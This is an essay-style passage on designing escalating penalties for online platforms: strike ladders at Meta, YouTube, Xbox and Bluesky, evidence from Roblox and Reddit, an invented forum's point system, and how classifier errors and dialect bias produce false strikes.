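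Suspending people for a day instead of an hour prevented about the same share of people from reoffending, whatever their history. Reoffending fell by 1.6 percentage points among people with no earlier violations, 1.9 points among those with one to four, and 1.8 points among those with five or more. Gleason and colleagues emphasize that longer suspensions worked best on people with no earlier violations, whose reoffending fell by 12.6% in relative terms, compared with 4.4% for those with five or more. That relative reduction was larger because people with no earlier violations reoffended much less to begin with.

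However, people with no history of violations spent 5.1% less time on Roblox after the longer suspension, while frequent violators spent about the same amount of time as before. If the benefit per suspension is similar for both groups but first offenders spend less time on the platform afterward, it makes sense to save the longer suspensions for people with a record. This is a better argument for rising penalties than the headline result, which on its own would suggest being toughest on first offenders.

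Neither experiment tested an entire ladder. Such a test would require a platform to assign some users to rising penalties and others to constant ones, then follow both groups through several violations. The longest suspension in the study was also only three days, so the results don't show how a thirty-day suspension would work. Research outside the internet doesn't settle the question either. Gleason and colleagues review one study in which drivers with longer license suspensions offended less and another in which harsher school suspensions failed to deter students. They also cite legal scholars who consider escalation misguided. Roblox has nevertheless used the findings in its policies, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*. Gleason suggests there that platforms combine longer suspensions with educational measures,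 whose effects might last longer.

### Users who leave or get worse

The rate of violations can fall because people learned the rule or because they stopped taking part. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these outcomes in 11.8 million cases in which Reddit moderators posted a message about removed content between 2021 and 2025. They estimated the probability that each user withdrew (their posting fell unusually sharply) or resisted (moderators kept acting against them). They counted doing neither as compliance.

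After removals for harmful or illegal content, users had an average 14.5% probability of withdrawing and 76.5% probability of complying, compared with 8.1% and 87.8% after removals for formatting mistakes. Long explanations were associated with more resistance, and the association was much stronger for harmful content than for account problems such as being too new to post. The researchers describe serious violations as "stoppable but not easily changeable" through the wording of a message, and they recommend graduated enforcement instead for users who commit them.

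That recommendation goes beyond the study's data, which include no comparison of penalties. The study is observational, so people who post harmful content may be more likely to leave or to offend again whatever anyone tells them. It also counts users as compliant if their later violations went undetected. The same caution applies to the finding that users complied more often after messages from bots than from human moderators. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, which often aren't misconduct, although the difference in compliance also appeared within each type of violation.

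The heaviest penalties have had mixed effects on the people around them. In 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities at once. Research summarized in *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) found that 15.6% of the affected users left Reddit. Toxic comments generally declined among those who stayed, but a small group became drastically more toxic. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found an overall decline in toxicity of 4.08%, but among the 13,963 remaining users, most of those whose toxicity changed significantly became more toxic. In *The Great Ban* (2024), the difference in toxicity between people who left and people who stayed was larger than the change among those who stayed. Much of the improvement on Reddit thus seems to have come from people leaving. Some people who leave a platform move to less regulated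 ones, so its statistics can improve while the behavior continues elsewhere.

Unlike banning members one by one, closing a community punishes people who may have broken no rule, and that alone could explain some of the anger. There is less evidence on individual suspensions. *I'll be back* (2021) compared the tweets of accounts before Twitter suspended them and after it restored them, and found similar levels of disgust and of positive and negative sentiment. But Twitter may have restored some of those accounts because it had suspended them by mistake, and their owners would have had no behavior to correct.

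Averages like these hide people who react in opposite ways, and several researchers conclude that platforms should tailor moderation to the user. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) cites the field studies as support for gradual and personalized moderation. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, used 753 characteristics of 16,828 users affected by the Reddit closures to estimate how many would become more or less active or toxic. Personalized messages did better in experiments by Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, though the users were language models.

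A serious objection to applying this to penalties is that it treats like cases differently. A platform might give Ana one day and another member seven for the same insult and the same record, because a model predicts from their writing style that they will react differently. The wording of a warning is much easier to vary without this problem. The kind of prediction Tessa and her colleagues produced, about groups of users, could also help a platform choose one ladder of penalties for everybody.

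## Setting the rungs: how many, what kind and how far apart

A platform that chooses one ladder for everyone still has to decide how many rungs it should have, what each one takes away from the user and how quickly the penalties grow. Large services have made very different choices.

Penalties on Facebook increase until the tenth strike, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. YouTube typically gives a warning first and may remove a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Bluesky's *Updates to Our Moderation Process* (2025) introduced four severity levels on a social network of 40 million users. Xbox (2023) announced a system for Microsoft's game service in which more serious violations receive more strikes. The announcement gives some of the thresholds, and TechRaptor's news story *Xbox Introduced Strike Based Enforcement System Against Hate Speech Cheating More* lists the rest.

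| Service | What a violation adds | Temporary penalties | Top of the ladder | How long strikes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Facebook | Usually one strike | 1 strike: warning. 2–6: limits on particular features. 7: 1 day without creating content. 8: 3 days. 9: 7 days. 10 or more: 30 days | Meta disables the account after continued violations (no number given) | 1 year |
| YouTube | A warning, then one strike each time | First strike: 1 week without posting. Second: 2 weeks | Third strike: possible permanent removal | 90 days |
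| Bluesky | A low, moderate, high or critical rating | Warnings, then temporary suspensions (no lengths given) | Permanent ban, immediate for critical violations | No period given |
| Xbox | One or more strikes, depending on severity | 1–2 strikes: 1 day without social features. 3: 3 days. 4: 7 days. 5: 14 days. 6: 21 days. 7: 60 days | 8 strikes: one year without social features | 6 months |

### How many rungs

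A ladder can have fewer rungs than strikes. A Facebook user who gets ten strikes faces only six different penalties, because strikes two to six all limit particular features. YouTube has three penalties before permanent removal.

A short ladder is easier to remember and removes a persistent offender sooner. Every extra rung allows one more violation, which is often aimed at someone. More rungs are useful because violations vary a lot in severity. In *Content Moderation Remedies*, law professor Goldman (2021) describes severity as a scale from 0, for no violation, to 100, for the worst possible one. Goldman expects each service to pick a point above which it always removes the content or account, and to scale the penalty below that point. A forum that has only a warning and a ban gives every violation below that point the same warning.

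Instagram's ladder has almost no middle rungs, as the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) shows. The Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, upheld a permanent ban on an account that had threatened a journalist. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before Meta permanently disables an account, it only bars it from live broadcasting, for periods that lengthen with the severity of the violation and the account's record. The Board criticized the "significant gulf in severity" between those two penalties and called for more steps in between.

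The Board found a similar gap for the most serious violations, where Meta can either ban the user permanently or let ordinary strikes accumulate. It suggested a long, fixed-term suspension when there are mitigating circumstances, as Meta already allows for public figures who incite violence during civil unrest.

Extra rungs help only if moderators, or a model, can reliably tell a case that deserves three days from one that deserves seven. The grades also have to measure one thing at a time. Bluesky's critical level covers both threats of immediate real-world harm and patterns of behavior that show an intent to abuse the platform. A pattern is part of the user's record, so if it raises the grade and the record then raises the penalty again, the same earlier violations count twice.

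### What each rung takes away

In 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her look drunk. YouTube removed it, Twitter left it up, and Facebook left it up but showed a notice about fact-checks to people who tried to share it. Goldman uses the episode to argue that services have more options than leaving a post up or taking it down. He catalogs about three dozen remedies that services have used. Some affect a single post or a whole account, and others reduce visibility or earnings. League of Legends, for example, made some players wait longer to join a game, and moderators of a Christian community on Reddit paired abusive users with mediators in private chat rooms.

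Many of these remedies would make poor rungs. A "shadowban", for instance, leaves a user's posts visible only to that user, who may never find out. Like the hidden comments on Facebook, it is unlikely to teach the user anything.

Goldman recommends milder remedies when a service suspects a violation but can't prove it. A warning label, for example, leaves a post available while more facts come out. But adding a strike at the same time would be a mistake, because the user's later penalties would then rest partly on a guess.

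The mildest rung on most ladders is a warning. In 2019, YouTube added one that comes before the first strike. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported that 94% of people who received a first strike never got a second. Xbox reported that only a third of the players it suspended in 2022 received a second suspension. Like Meta's 80%, these figures lack a comparison group, and the two companies drew different designs from them. YouTube now starts with a warning that carries no penalty, while Xbox suspends players from social features for a day at the first strike.

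YouTube's warning comes with optional training on the policy the user broke. If the user completes it, the warning can expire after 90 days, but breaking the same policy again in that time may bring a strike. This gives the user a reason to read the rule.

#### Matching the penalty to the behavior

The designer has to choose what a user loses after the warning. According to Xbox's *Community Standards*, suspensions restrict the features "most closely associated with the problematic behavior". A player who sends abusive messages can lose messaging, and one who uploads offensive clips can lose the ability to upload.

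A penalty matched to the violation stops the behavior while the penalty is in force and leaves the rest of the account alone, which limits the damage if the finding was wrong. It also affects everyone who misbehaves in that way, whereas an unrelated penalty can affect one user severely and another not at all.

Instagram's restriction on live broadcasting has this problem. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of those never do. For a smaller account, the restriction takes away something the user didn't have, so the permanent ban may be the first penalty with any practical effect. Meta had restricted the account in the Board's case ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and its owner kept posting.

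For violations in ordinary posts, the Oversight Board proposed temporarily putting the account in read-only mode, which stops the user from posting but still lets them look at the site. The Board thought this would be more likely to change behavior, but it cites no test of that.

YouTube used to have a similar mismatch. Before the 2019 changes, according to Adweek's *Three Strikes Is Still an Out*, a first strike against a video could bring a 90-day freeze on livestreaming, while a second brought a two-week freeze on uploads. Someone who posted videos that broke the rules but never streamed lost nothing from a first strike. A first strike now blocks uploads, livestreams and several related features for a week.

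Read-only mode is a good default for a small forum that can't switch off features one by one. If it also blocks private messages, it prevents the user from continuing the quarrel there. Locking the user out completely makes more sense when reading is part of the harm, for example when someone uses the site to keep track of a former partner.

Neither penalty fixes an offensive profile. On December 2, 2026, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a case about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture. According to Meta, the account had posted nothing else. Meta removed the picture, applied a severe strike and a feature limit, and disabled the account. Xbox automatically assigns a new name to a player with a bad one, which fits the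 violation more closely. That may be enough for a crude joke, but if the profile shows that the account exists to promote a hate group, a new name doesn't change the account's purpose.

A permanent ban is the sanction least closely matched to the behavior, because it takes away everything. Goldman points out that it removes posts that broke no rule, and can cut people off from the company's other services or from unrelated websites where they log in with the same account. A permanently suspended Xbox player forfeits game licenses, remaining subscription time and any account balance. The ordinary Xbox ladder avoids most of these losses. Even at eight strikes, the player keeps purchased games and can play them alone.

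### How quickly the penalties grow

A designer can require more violations before heavy penalties begin. Meta did this on Facebook in February 2023, when it moved most posting restrictions to the seventh violation. Bickert acknowledged that under the old system some well-intentioned people ended up in "Facebook jail" without understanding what they had done wrong or whether Meta had made a mistake. One of her examples is someone who posts a friend's name and address to invite people to a party, which can look like exposing private information. The Oversight Board and Meta's civil rights auditors had also pressed for more proportionate penalties.

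Based on its 80% figure, Meta chose to rely on explanations for users with few strikes and save heavier penalties for those who kept breaking the rules. It also expected to identify persistent violators faster, which makes sense because users collect no strikes while blocked. Someone who breaks the rules at every opportunity is blocked from posting for 11 days (1 + 3 + 7) before the tenth strike on the current ladder. If every strike from the fifth onward brought a 30-day block, that person would be blocked for 150 days before the tenth.

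Those 150 days would also protect other people, at least if he had no second account. Bickert expected no material effect on the prevalence of violating content, because Meta would still remove the same posts. But Meta may remove a post only after its target has seen it, so a ladder whose serious penalties start at the seventh strike does little to protect the target of a sixth insult. Meta did keep some limits on posting in groups before the seventh strike, and immediate consequences for categories such as terrorism and child exploitation. Bickert says Meta chose the seventh strike based on an internal analysis, but she doesn't say how the fifth or the ninth would have compared.

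Meta gives two different thresholds for its 30-day penalty. Its page *Disabling accounts* says users may receive 30-day restrictions after five strikes, while *Restricting accounts* says ten. The Oversight Board pointed out the contradiction in June 2026, but *Disabling accounts* still said five in late July. That number may be left over from the older, faster ladder. Under the ten-strike threshold, a user with six strikes would lose a feature such as posting in groups, but under the five-strike threshold they could be barred from posting anywhere for a month. The Board also noted that Meta was giving AI assistants a larger role in explaining its rules, and an assistant that drew on both pages could give that user either answer.

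The Board wants platforms to publish every threshold, including the one for a permanent ban. Meta has such a number but doesn't give it on either page. If Meta published it, a calculating user could break the rules until he was one strike short of the ban, but he would then stop, at least until a strike expired.

Each suspension is usually a few times as long as the last, as in Facebook's 1, 3, 7 and 30 days. Two extra days triple a one-day suspension but hardly change a 30-day one. The choice of exact lengths is mostly guesswork. The Roblox experiments stopped at three days, so designers can't use them to decide whether the next step should be seven days or fourteen.

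Long suspensions also take up much of the time before strikes expire. An Xbox player who earns one strike at a time spends 107 days suspended before he can earn an eighth, and his first strike expires after about 182 days. If he can't offend while suspended, he has about 75 days to commit all eight violations. The one-year suspension will therefore mostly affect players who offend very often or whose violations earn several strikes each.

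A suspension can also pass unnoticed if the user is away. YouTube prevents this by starting the penalty on the date the user acknowledges it.

### An example ladder

Counting every violation equally would put a mild insult and a hateful one on the same rung. Meta deals with this by keeping a separate threshold for severe strikes. Xbox keeps one total but gives more strikes for worse violations. TechRaptor lists one strike for profanity or cheating, two for harassment and three for hate speech, so a first hate speech violation leads straight to a three-day suspension.

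The invented forum can replace its four-rung ladder with a weighted one. Low-severity violations add 1 point, moderate ones 2 and high-severity ones 4. Points expire after a year. After each violation, the forum adds up the member's unexpired points and applies the matching penalty. Critical violations, such as Ben's threat, go to a separate track.

| Current points | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Warning |
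| 3–4 | 24-hour suspension |
| 5–6 | 7-day suspension |
| 7–9 | 30-day suspension |
| 10 or more | Permanent ban |

During a suspension, members can read the forum but can't post or send messages. Missing tags and badly formatted titles add no points, since moderators can fix them.

Ana calls someone an idiot in January and gets 1 point and a warning. In March she follows another member from thread to thread to mock him. A moderator grades this as a moderate violation, worth 2 points, which brings her to 3 and a 24-hour suspension. A low-grade insult in June brings her to 4 points and another 24-hour suspension. In November a second moderate violation brings her to 6 points and a seven-day suspension. When she insults someone again the following February, her first point has expired, so the new one brings her back to 6 and she gets another seven days. Without the expiry she would have 7 points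 and a 30-day suspension.

Marek first breaks the rules by posting another member's phone number and urging people to call her. The moderator grades the violation as high severity, so Marek gets 4 points and a 24-hour suspension without a prior warning. Three weeks later, a moderate violation brings him to 6 points and a seven-day suspension. In April he posts someone else's number, reaches 10 points and is permanently banned.

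Marek never served a 30-day suspension, because his last violation carried him past that rung. The forum could require one before any ban on this track, but it would then have to take back someone who had twice exposed members to harassment. His first penalty of 24 hours may also seem too light. If high violations added 5 points instead of 4, he would have started with seven days, but any two high violations in a year would then bring a ban, rather than three.

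A designer can check the spacing of the rungs against the kinds of members the forum expects. The table below uses the earlier monthly chances of a violation: 10% for ordinary members, 30% for very active ordinary members and 50% for persistent offenders. It assumes that everyone starts with a clean record and commits at most one violation a month, that every violation is low-severity, and that penalties don't change anyone's behavior.

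| Penalty reached within a year | Ordinary members | Very active ordinary members | Persistent offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour suspension (3 points) | 11% | 75% | 98% |
| 7-day suspension (5 points) | 0.4% | 28% | 81% |
| 30-day suspension (7 points) | 0.005% | 4% | 39% |
| Permanent ban (10 points) | Almost 0% | 0.02% | 2% |

On these assumptions, the ladder hardly ever bans even persistent offenders for petty violations alone. Lowering the ban threshold from 10 points to 7 would remove 39% of persistent offenders in a year, but also 4% of very active ordinary members, who may write much of what others come to read. A forum that accepts von Hirsch's view of petty violations would keep the threshold at 10 or not let such violations lead to a ban at all.

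## Keeping a user's record: what counts, for how long, and how errors add up

The invented forum bans a member at ten points, which is fair only if each point stands for a real violation that should still count. Some points won't, so moderators need an entry for every violation to find and correct them. A running total doesn't show where the points came from.

### What an entry should hold

The forum's entry for Ana's insult in January might look like this:

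| Field | Ana's entry | What moderators can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Her post, the messages around it and the date she posted it | Check whether she broke the rule |
| Rule | "No insults", version 3 | Judge her by the wording that applied at the time |
| Severity grade | Low, 1 point | Recalculate her penalty if the grade changes |
| Model | Version 12, confidence 0.93 | Recheck other findings by the same version |
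| Human review | None | See that no person has confirmed the finding |
| Notice | Sent January 8, opened January 9 | Separate what she did before the warning from what she did after it |
| Appeal | None so far | Correct the record if she wins |
| Expiry | January 8 of the next year | Stop counting the point |

Bluesky's moderation software, Ozone, can store much of this. In the data format reproduced in pub.dev's *toolsOzoneModerationDefs top-level constant*, a takedown can carry up to five policy names, a severity level, a number of strikes and an expiry date. If the moderator leaves the date blank, even by mistake, the strike never expires. The takedown entry has no field for the policy's version. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026) describes a newer activity log that records who handled a report, when, and which steps the software took by itself, though such a log can't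 show whether the person read the post before acting.

On Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host, posts that moderators delete as a penalty stay deleted even if the author wins an appeal, according to Mastodon's documentation. Moderators can avoid this by hiding a post until the appeal period ends.

Recording the model's version is most useful when one error affects many people at once. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If a platform records the date and model version with every strike, it can recheck all the strikes from such a period without waiting for people to appeal.

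A confidence score is useful only alongside the model version that produced it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four language models to classify test statements as hateful or not and to give their confidence. MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of its errors. GLM-5.3-Flash's scores were much better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Its score for a randomly chosen correct answer was higher than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time, compared with 78% for MiniMax. The same score may therefore deserve far more trust from one model than from another.

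### Which violations count, and for how long

Not every removal should bring a strike. Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025) exempts people who post their own financial information, which Meta removes to protect them from fraud. YouTube gives no strike when it removes a video because of a court order. But it may give a strike for a video the user has already deleted, and deleting a video doesn't remove its strike. Otherwise someone could post abuse, wait until the target had read it, and then delete it to avoid a strike.

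Meta also gives no strike for most violations that are more than 90 days old when it finds them. For more severe violations, the limit is four years. This protects people whose enemies search years of posts for something to report. The limit is separate from the expiry window, which is a year on Facebook and Instagram.

In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, about three clean months offset one bad month, which fits a 90-day window. But suppose the violation is rarer, with persistent offenders committing it in 10% of months and other members in 1%. One violation then multiplies the odds that a member is a persistent offender by 10, while a clean month multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it takes about 24 clean months to offset one violation.

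On the livestreaming service Twitch, most minor violations, such as cheating in a game, expire after 90 days, while hateful conduct stays on the account for one to two years, according to Engadget's *Twitch community guideline violations will now disappear from accounts*. Before Twitch introduced these time limits, small violations piled up until long-time streamers got suspended.

A month without violations is evidence of better behavior only if the person was posting. If strikes expire while someone is away, a harasser can stay away until they expire and come back with a clear record. A forum could instead count only the months in which the member posted something.

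The designer also has to choose between one total and a separate count for each rule. Twitch lengthens suspensions for repeated violations in the same policy category, according to the trade publication Net Influencer. YouTube used to give a channel one warning in its lifetime and now gives one for each policy, according to YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*. In 2025, Bluesky replaced separate tracking for each policy with a single record. Separate counts are more lenient toward people who are still learning the rules, but they also let someone harass one person, spam another and get a first-time penalty for each. The invented forum keeps one total because its points already give minor violations less weight.

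### Clearing a strike by training

Meta lets users erase a first strike by completing a short course on the rule they broke. According to Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024), users can do this only once in 12 months, and not for the most serious violations, such as selling high-risk drugs. The notice lets users either appeal the decision or remove the warning.

Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) covers about three months in early 2025. On Facebook, over 7.1 million people opened the notice offering the course, 2.6 million started it and 2.1 million finished, so about 30% of those who saw the offer cleared their strike. On Instagram, about 40% did. Meta says people who cleared a first strike became less likely to break the same rule again. But people who choose to take a course probably care more about the rules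 than people who ignore it, and Meta gives no comparison that would show whether the course itself made the difference.

In the survey that came with the course, nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% chose "You misunderstood my post". That is more than 700,000 people in three months who thought Meta had misread them and still picked the course. Some of them were surely wrong, but a short course with a certain result is more attractive than an appeal that may fail, so innocent people will take it too. They use up their one chance for the year, and Meta's mistake never appears among the overturned decisions.

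The forum should therefore record whether a strike was "cleared" or "overturned" and let members appeal a strike even after they clear it. A person should also check a sample of the posts that members say the model misread.

### Linked and hijacked accounts

In the Oversight Board's case about threats to a journalist, Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same user, two of which had targeted her too. YouTube can go further and remove all of a creator's channels if he uses another channel to get around a restriction, including new channels and ones in which he repeatedly or prominently appears.

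Linking accounts closes the loophole that weakened suspensions on Roblox. But a link may be wrong, for example because two brothers share a tablet, so it needs its own entry with the evidence and a way to appeal. Merging two records requires more certainty than blocking a new account during a suspension, because one wrong link could give someone years of another person's strikes.

Some people told the Board that Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers took over the accounts. Abusive posts should come down whoever wrote them, but the strikes shouldn't count against an owner who had lost control of the account. Because it is easy to falsely claim a takeover, the forum should keep a record of when each post was made and any sign of a takeover, such as a changed password or a login from a new country.

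### Several old violations found at once

Suppose a member reports one of Tom's posts, and a moderator scrolls back and finds five low-grade insults from the past two months that nobody had noticed. Tom gets 5 points and a seven-day suspension if each insult counts separately, but only a warning if they count as one step. Under its rules, Meta may count several posts as a single strike if it removes them together without notifying the user at each removal.

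The main argument for moving Tom up only one step is that he never received the lower sanctions, which are meant to warn him. He might have stopped if a moderator had caught his first insult, so a larger penalty would partly result from the forum's slowness. The five findings also may not be fully independent. If a model made them all in one scan and misread the same expression each time, they amount to one mistake.

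The Oversight Board similarly argued that the man who threatened the journalist lost opportunities to understand what he had done wrong and correct himself, because Meta acted on several of his violations only during an escalated review. I find this argument weak in his case. He lacked notice about particular posts, but Meta had already restricted his account ten times and warned him after earlier violations.

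There are also reasons to count violations separately when a moderator finds several at once. Five insults can hurt five people no matter when they are found, and they are about as good a sign of a persistent offender as five insults caught one at a time. Counting them together also rewards speed, because a member could post forty insults overnight and get a single strike. And some violations don't need a prior warning, because everyone already knows they are wrong, such as publishing a stranger's phone number and urging people to call her.

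A workable compromise is to count all low-grade violations committed before the first notice as one step, and to give high-grade ones their full points. The forum can treat forty insults aimed at one person as a single campaign of harassment with a higher grade. All the posts stay in the entry, so the strike stands even if a reviewer clears one of them. Tom's next insult counts separately once he has opened the warning, or after a few days if he hasn't. Otherwise he could avoid further penalties by never reading his messages.

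### When a reviewer overturns an early strike

When a moderator reverses a takedown, Ozone's format lets them subtract strikes from the user's count. That corrects the total from then on, but the user may already have received heavier penalties because the total was too high. To correct those, the forum has to replay the record without the bad entry. Here is Ana's history from the example ladder, with and without her March violation:

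| Violation | Original total and penalty | Without the March violation |
|---|---|---|
| January, 1 point | 1: warning | 1: warning |
| March, 2 points | 3: 24 hours | Overturned |
| June, 1 point | 4: 24 hours | 2: warning |
| November, 2 points | 6: 7 days | 4: 24 hours |
| February, 1 point (January's has expired) | 6: 7 days | 4: 24 hours |

One wrong finding led to four penalties that were too heavy. The forum can't give Ana back the extra days she spent suspended, but it can correct the entries, end any suspension still running and tell her what changed. It could also take the extra days off a later suspension, though she would then get a lighter penalty for breaking a rule again.

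Some violations are possible only because of an earlier penalty. For example, people told the Oversight Board that Meta had disabled their new accounts because it doesn't let banned users open one. If the original ban was a mistake, the platform should normally remove the penalty for evading it too. But if Ana insults someone because she is angry about a wrongful suspension, the insult still counts as a violation.

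### How false strikes add up

Suppose a member posts 2,000 harmless items a year, the model wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and each wrong flag brings a strike. The expected number of false strikes is 2,000 × 0.001, or 2. If the errors are rare and independent of each other, their number follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k errors when λ are expected is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

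With λ = 2, the chances of zero, one and two false strikes are 13.5%, 27.1% and 27.1%. That leaves a 32% chance of three or more.

The 0.1% figure is pessimistic for the average user of a large platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that less than 1% of all Facebook and Instagram content was removed, and less than 0.1% was removed wrongly. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. These figures are consistent, because if 1% of posts are removed and 9% of those removals are wrong, the platform wrongly removes 0.09% of all posts. In addition, not every removal leads to a strike.

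But the model's error rate for one member can differ greatly from its average. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of another member's posts because it misreads her dialect or the subject she writes about. If she posts 2,000 times a year, she can expect 20 false strikes.

| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false strikes in a year | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of three or more in a year | 32% | Almost 100% |
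| Chance of ten or more in a year | 0.005% | 99.5% |
| Chance of three or more in a given 90-day window | 1.4% | 87% |

On the invented forum, three low-grade strikes bring a 24-hour suspension and ten bring a ban. If every false strike is low-grade, almost a third of innocent members with the lower error rate would be suspended within a year, but only about one in 20,000 would be banned. The member with the higher error rate would almost certainly be banned.

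A long ladder therefore protects people against random errors but not against systematic ones. At the lower rate, each extra strike before the ban makes a wrongful ban much less likely. At the higher rate, the forum would need 30 strikes to bring the risk down to about 2%, which would mean tolerating a lot of real abuse from other users.

Grading errors reduce the number of false violations it takes to ban someone. If the model grades every false violation as moderate, worth 2 points, five are enough, and even the member with the lower error rate has a 5% chance of being banned. If it grades them all as high, three are enough, and that member's chance is 32%.

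A shorter expiry window helps, but less than it appears from the table, because the 1.4% applies to one window chosen in advance. The chance of having three false strikes active at once at some point in a whole year is about 11%. For the member whose posts the model misreads, the chance of ever having ten active at once falls from 99.5% to nearly 30%, which is still far too high.

#### Why prolific users need a rate as well as a count

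A member who posts 20,000 items a year can expect 20 false strikes, even if the model is wrong only 0.1% of the time. A fixed strike limit would ban her for posting a lot. The forum can instead follow Rubinstein's tax authority, which punished only when errors exceeded the expected rate by some margin. With limits of 7 strikes for 2,000 items and 34 for 20,000, an innocent member at either volume has less than a 0.5% chance of reaching her limit.

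Judging by rate alone would be too lenient on someone who sends thirty real insults a year among thousands of pleasant messages, and a member could deliberately lower his rate by posting filler. So the forum should require both ten points and an unusually high rate before it bans anyone for low-grade violations. For serious violations, the count alone is enough to justify a ban.

Using a rate doesn't protect a member whose posts the model misreads, since 20 false strikes in 2,000 items is far above the limit of 7. Appeals would protect her only if nearly all of them succeeded. If she gets half of her false strikes overturned, she can still expect 10 a year and has a 54% chance of 10 or more.

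### Whose posts models misread

The tenfold difference in that example is an assumption, but a small number of posts of a kind the model often misreads can produce it. When Wang and Song tested MiniMax on HateCheck, a suite of short hateful and harmless statements, it wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 statements (16%) that quoted hate speech to challenge it. At that rate, a member would need only about 128 such posts among her 2,000 to collect 20 false strikes. Test suites are full of hard cases, so real posts may be easier to judge, but someone who regularly quotes racists to confront them could still collect many false strikes.

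Dialect is another source of error. Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a widely used toxicity classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than Standard American English. If the same threshold applies to every post, higher scores will usually push more harmless posts over it, though an average score doesn't give the false-positive rate. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion-recognition models it tested wrongly predicted anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, on tweets in African American English. If a severity grade depends on how angry a post sounds, people who write in that dialect could get extra points as well as extra strikes.

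In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur as an attack or in a reclaimed sense, as a term of pride or friendship. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though it was built to check conversations with AI models, so the task was unfamiliar. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Still, all eight systems did worst on the slur reclaimed within Black communities, where nearly all of them agreed with the community members no more often than chance would predict.

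When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, some models improved and others got worse. The model that improved most had become less likely to flag anything, including real abuse.

Newer models still show a gap between groups. In Wang and Song's test, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared sentences that differed only in the group's name, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false positives were reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. So the model reacted more to the way some members of a group talk than to the mention of the group.

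A low false-positive rate can also mislead. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on harmless posts that resemble hate speech, in eleven languages. One of the larger models had its lowest false-positive rate in Hindi written in Latin letters, where it flagged 20% of these posts, compared with 26% in English. But it also missed 77% of the implicit hate in Hindi, compared with 9% in English. It apparently flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi because it interpreted the language poorly, so the lower rate is not evidence that it treats Hindi speakers well.

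A small test can make a system's error rates appear to differ between groups when they don't. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has a 10% error rate in each of ten languages and the test has 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 9 percentage points by chance alone. A forum would need roughly 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups to tell a 0.1% false-positive rate from a 1% rate.

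Someone who reads a member's strikes together can spot this kind of error sooner, because they can see whether ten strikes were for the same word or for ten different insults. Before any suspension longer than a day, a person who knows the dialect or subject should read all of the member's active strikes. When that person overturns one, the forum should search other members' strikes from the same model version for the same expression.

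### How long to keep the record

A record detailed enough to correct mistakes also contains the worst things people have posted, along with some posts attributed to them that they never made. Marek's entry contains another member's phone number. A list of strikes for reclaimed slurs may reveal someone's race or sexuality. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows organizations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days for records like these.

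A strike can stay on a user's record after it expires. Ozone's format, for example, has one count for active strikes and another for every strike the account has ever received. Expired strikes can still influence moderators who see the total, so the forum should hide that total from whoever decides the next case.

The forum could keep the full entry until the strike has expired and any appeal is over. It could then delete the text and the member's name but keep the rule, grade, model version and appeal outcome for its error statistics. For a permanent ban, it needs to keep more so that it can recognize the person and hear a late appeal. Banned users also need access to their records. The Oversight Board says people should be able to download their history of violations and see the reasons for a ban after losing the account.

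A forum can check whether its model makes more errors on some groups' posts without recording which group each member belongs to. It can test the model on posts that volunteers from each community have written and labeled, which also gives it posts known to be harmless. It shouldn't guess members' race from their spelling and store the result, because that would create a privacy problem.

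## Deciding when one violation justifies skipping steps

The invented forum adds points for most violations but handles critical ones, such as Ben's threat with the knife, separately. Most large platforms also make exceptions to their graduated sanctions, so a single violation can lead straight to a permanent ban. According to Meta's *Account Integrity*, the company disables accounts for continued violations despite repeated warnings and restrictions, or for violations that pose severe safety risks.

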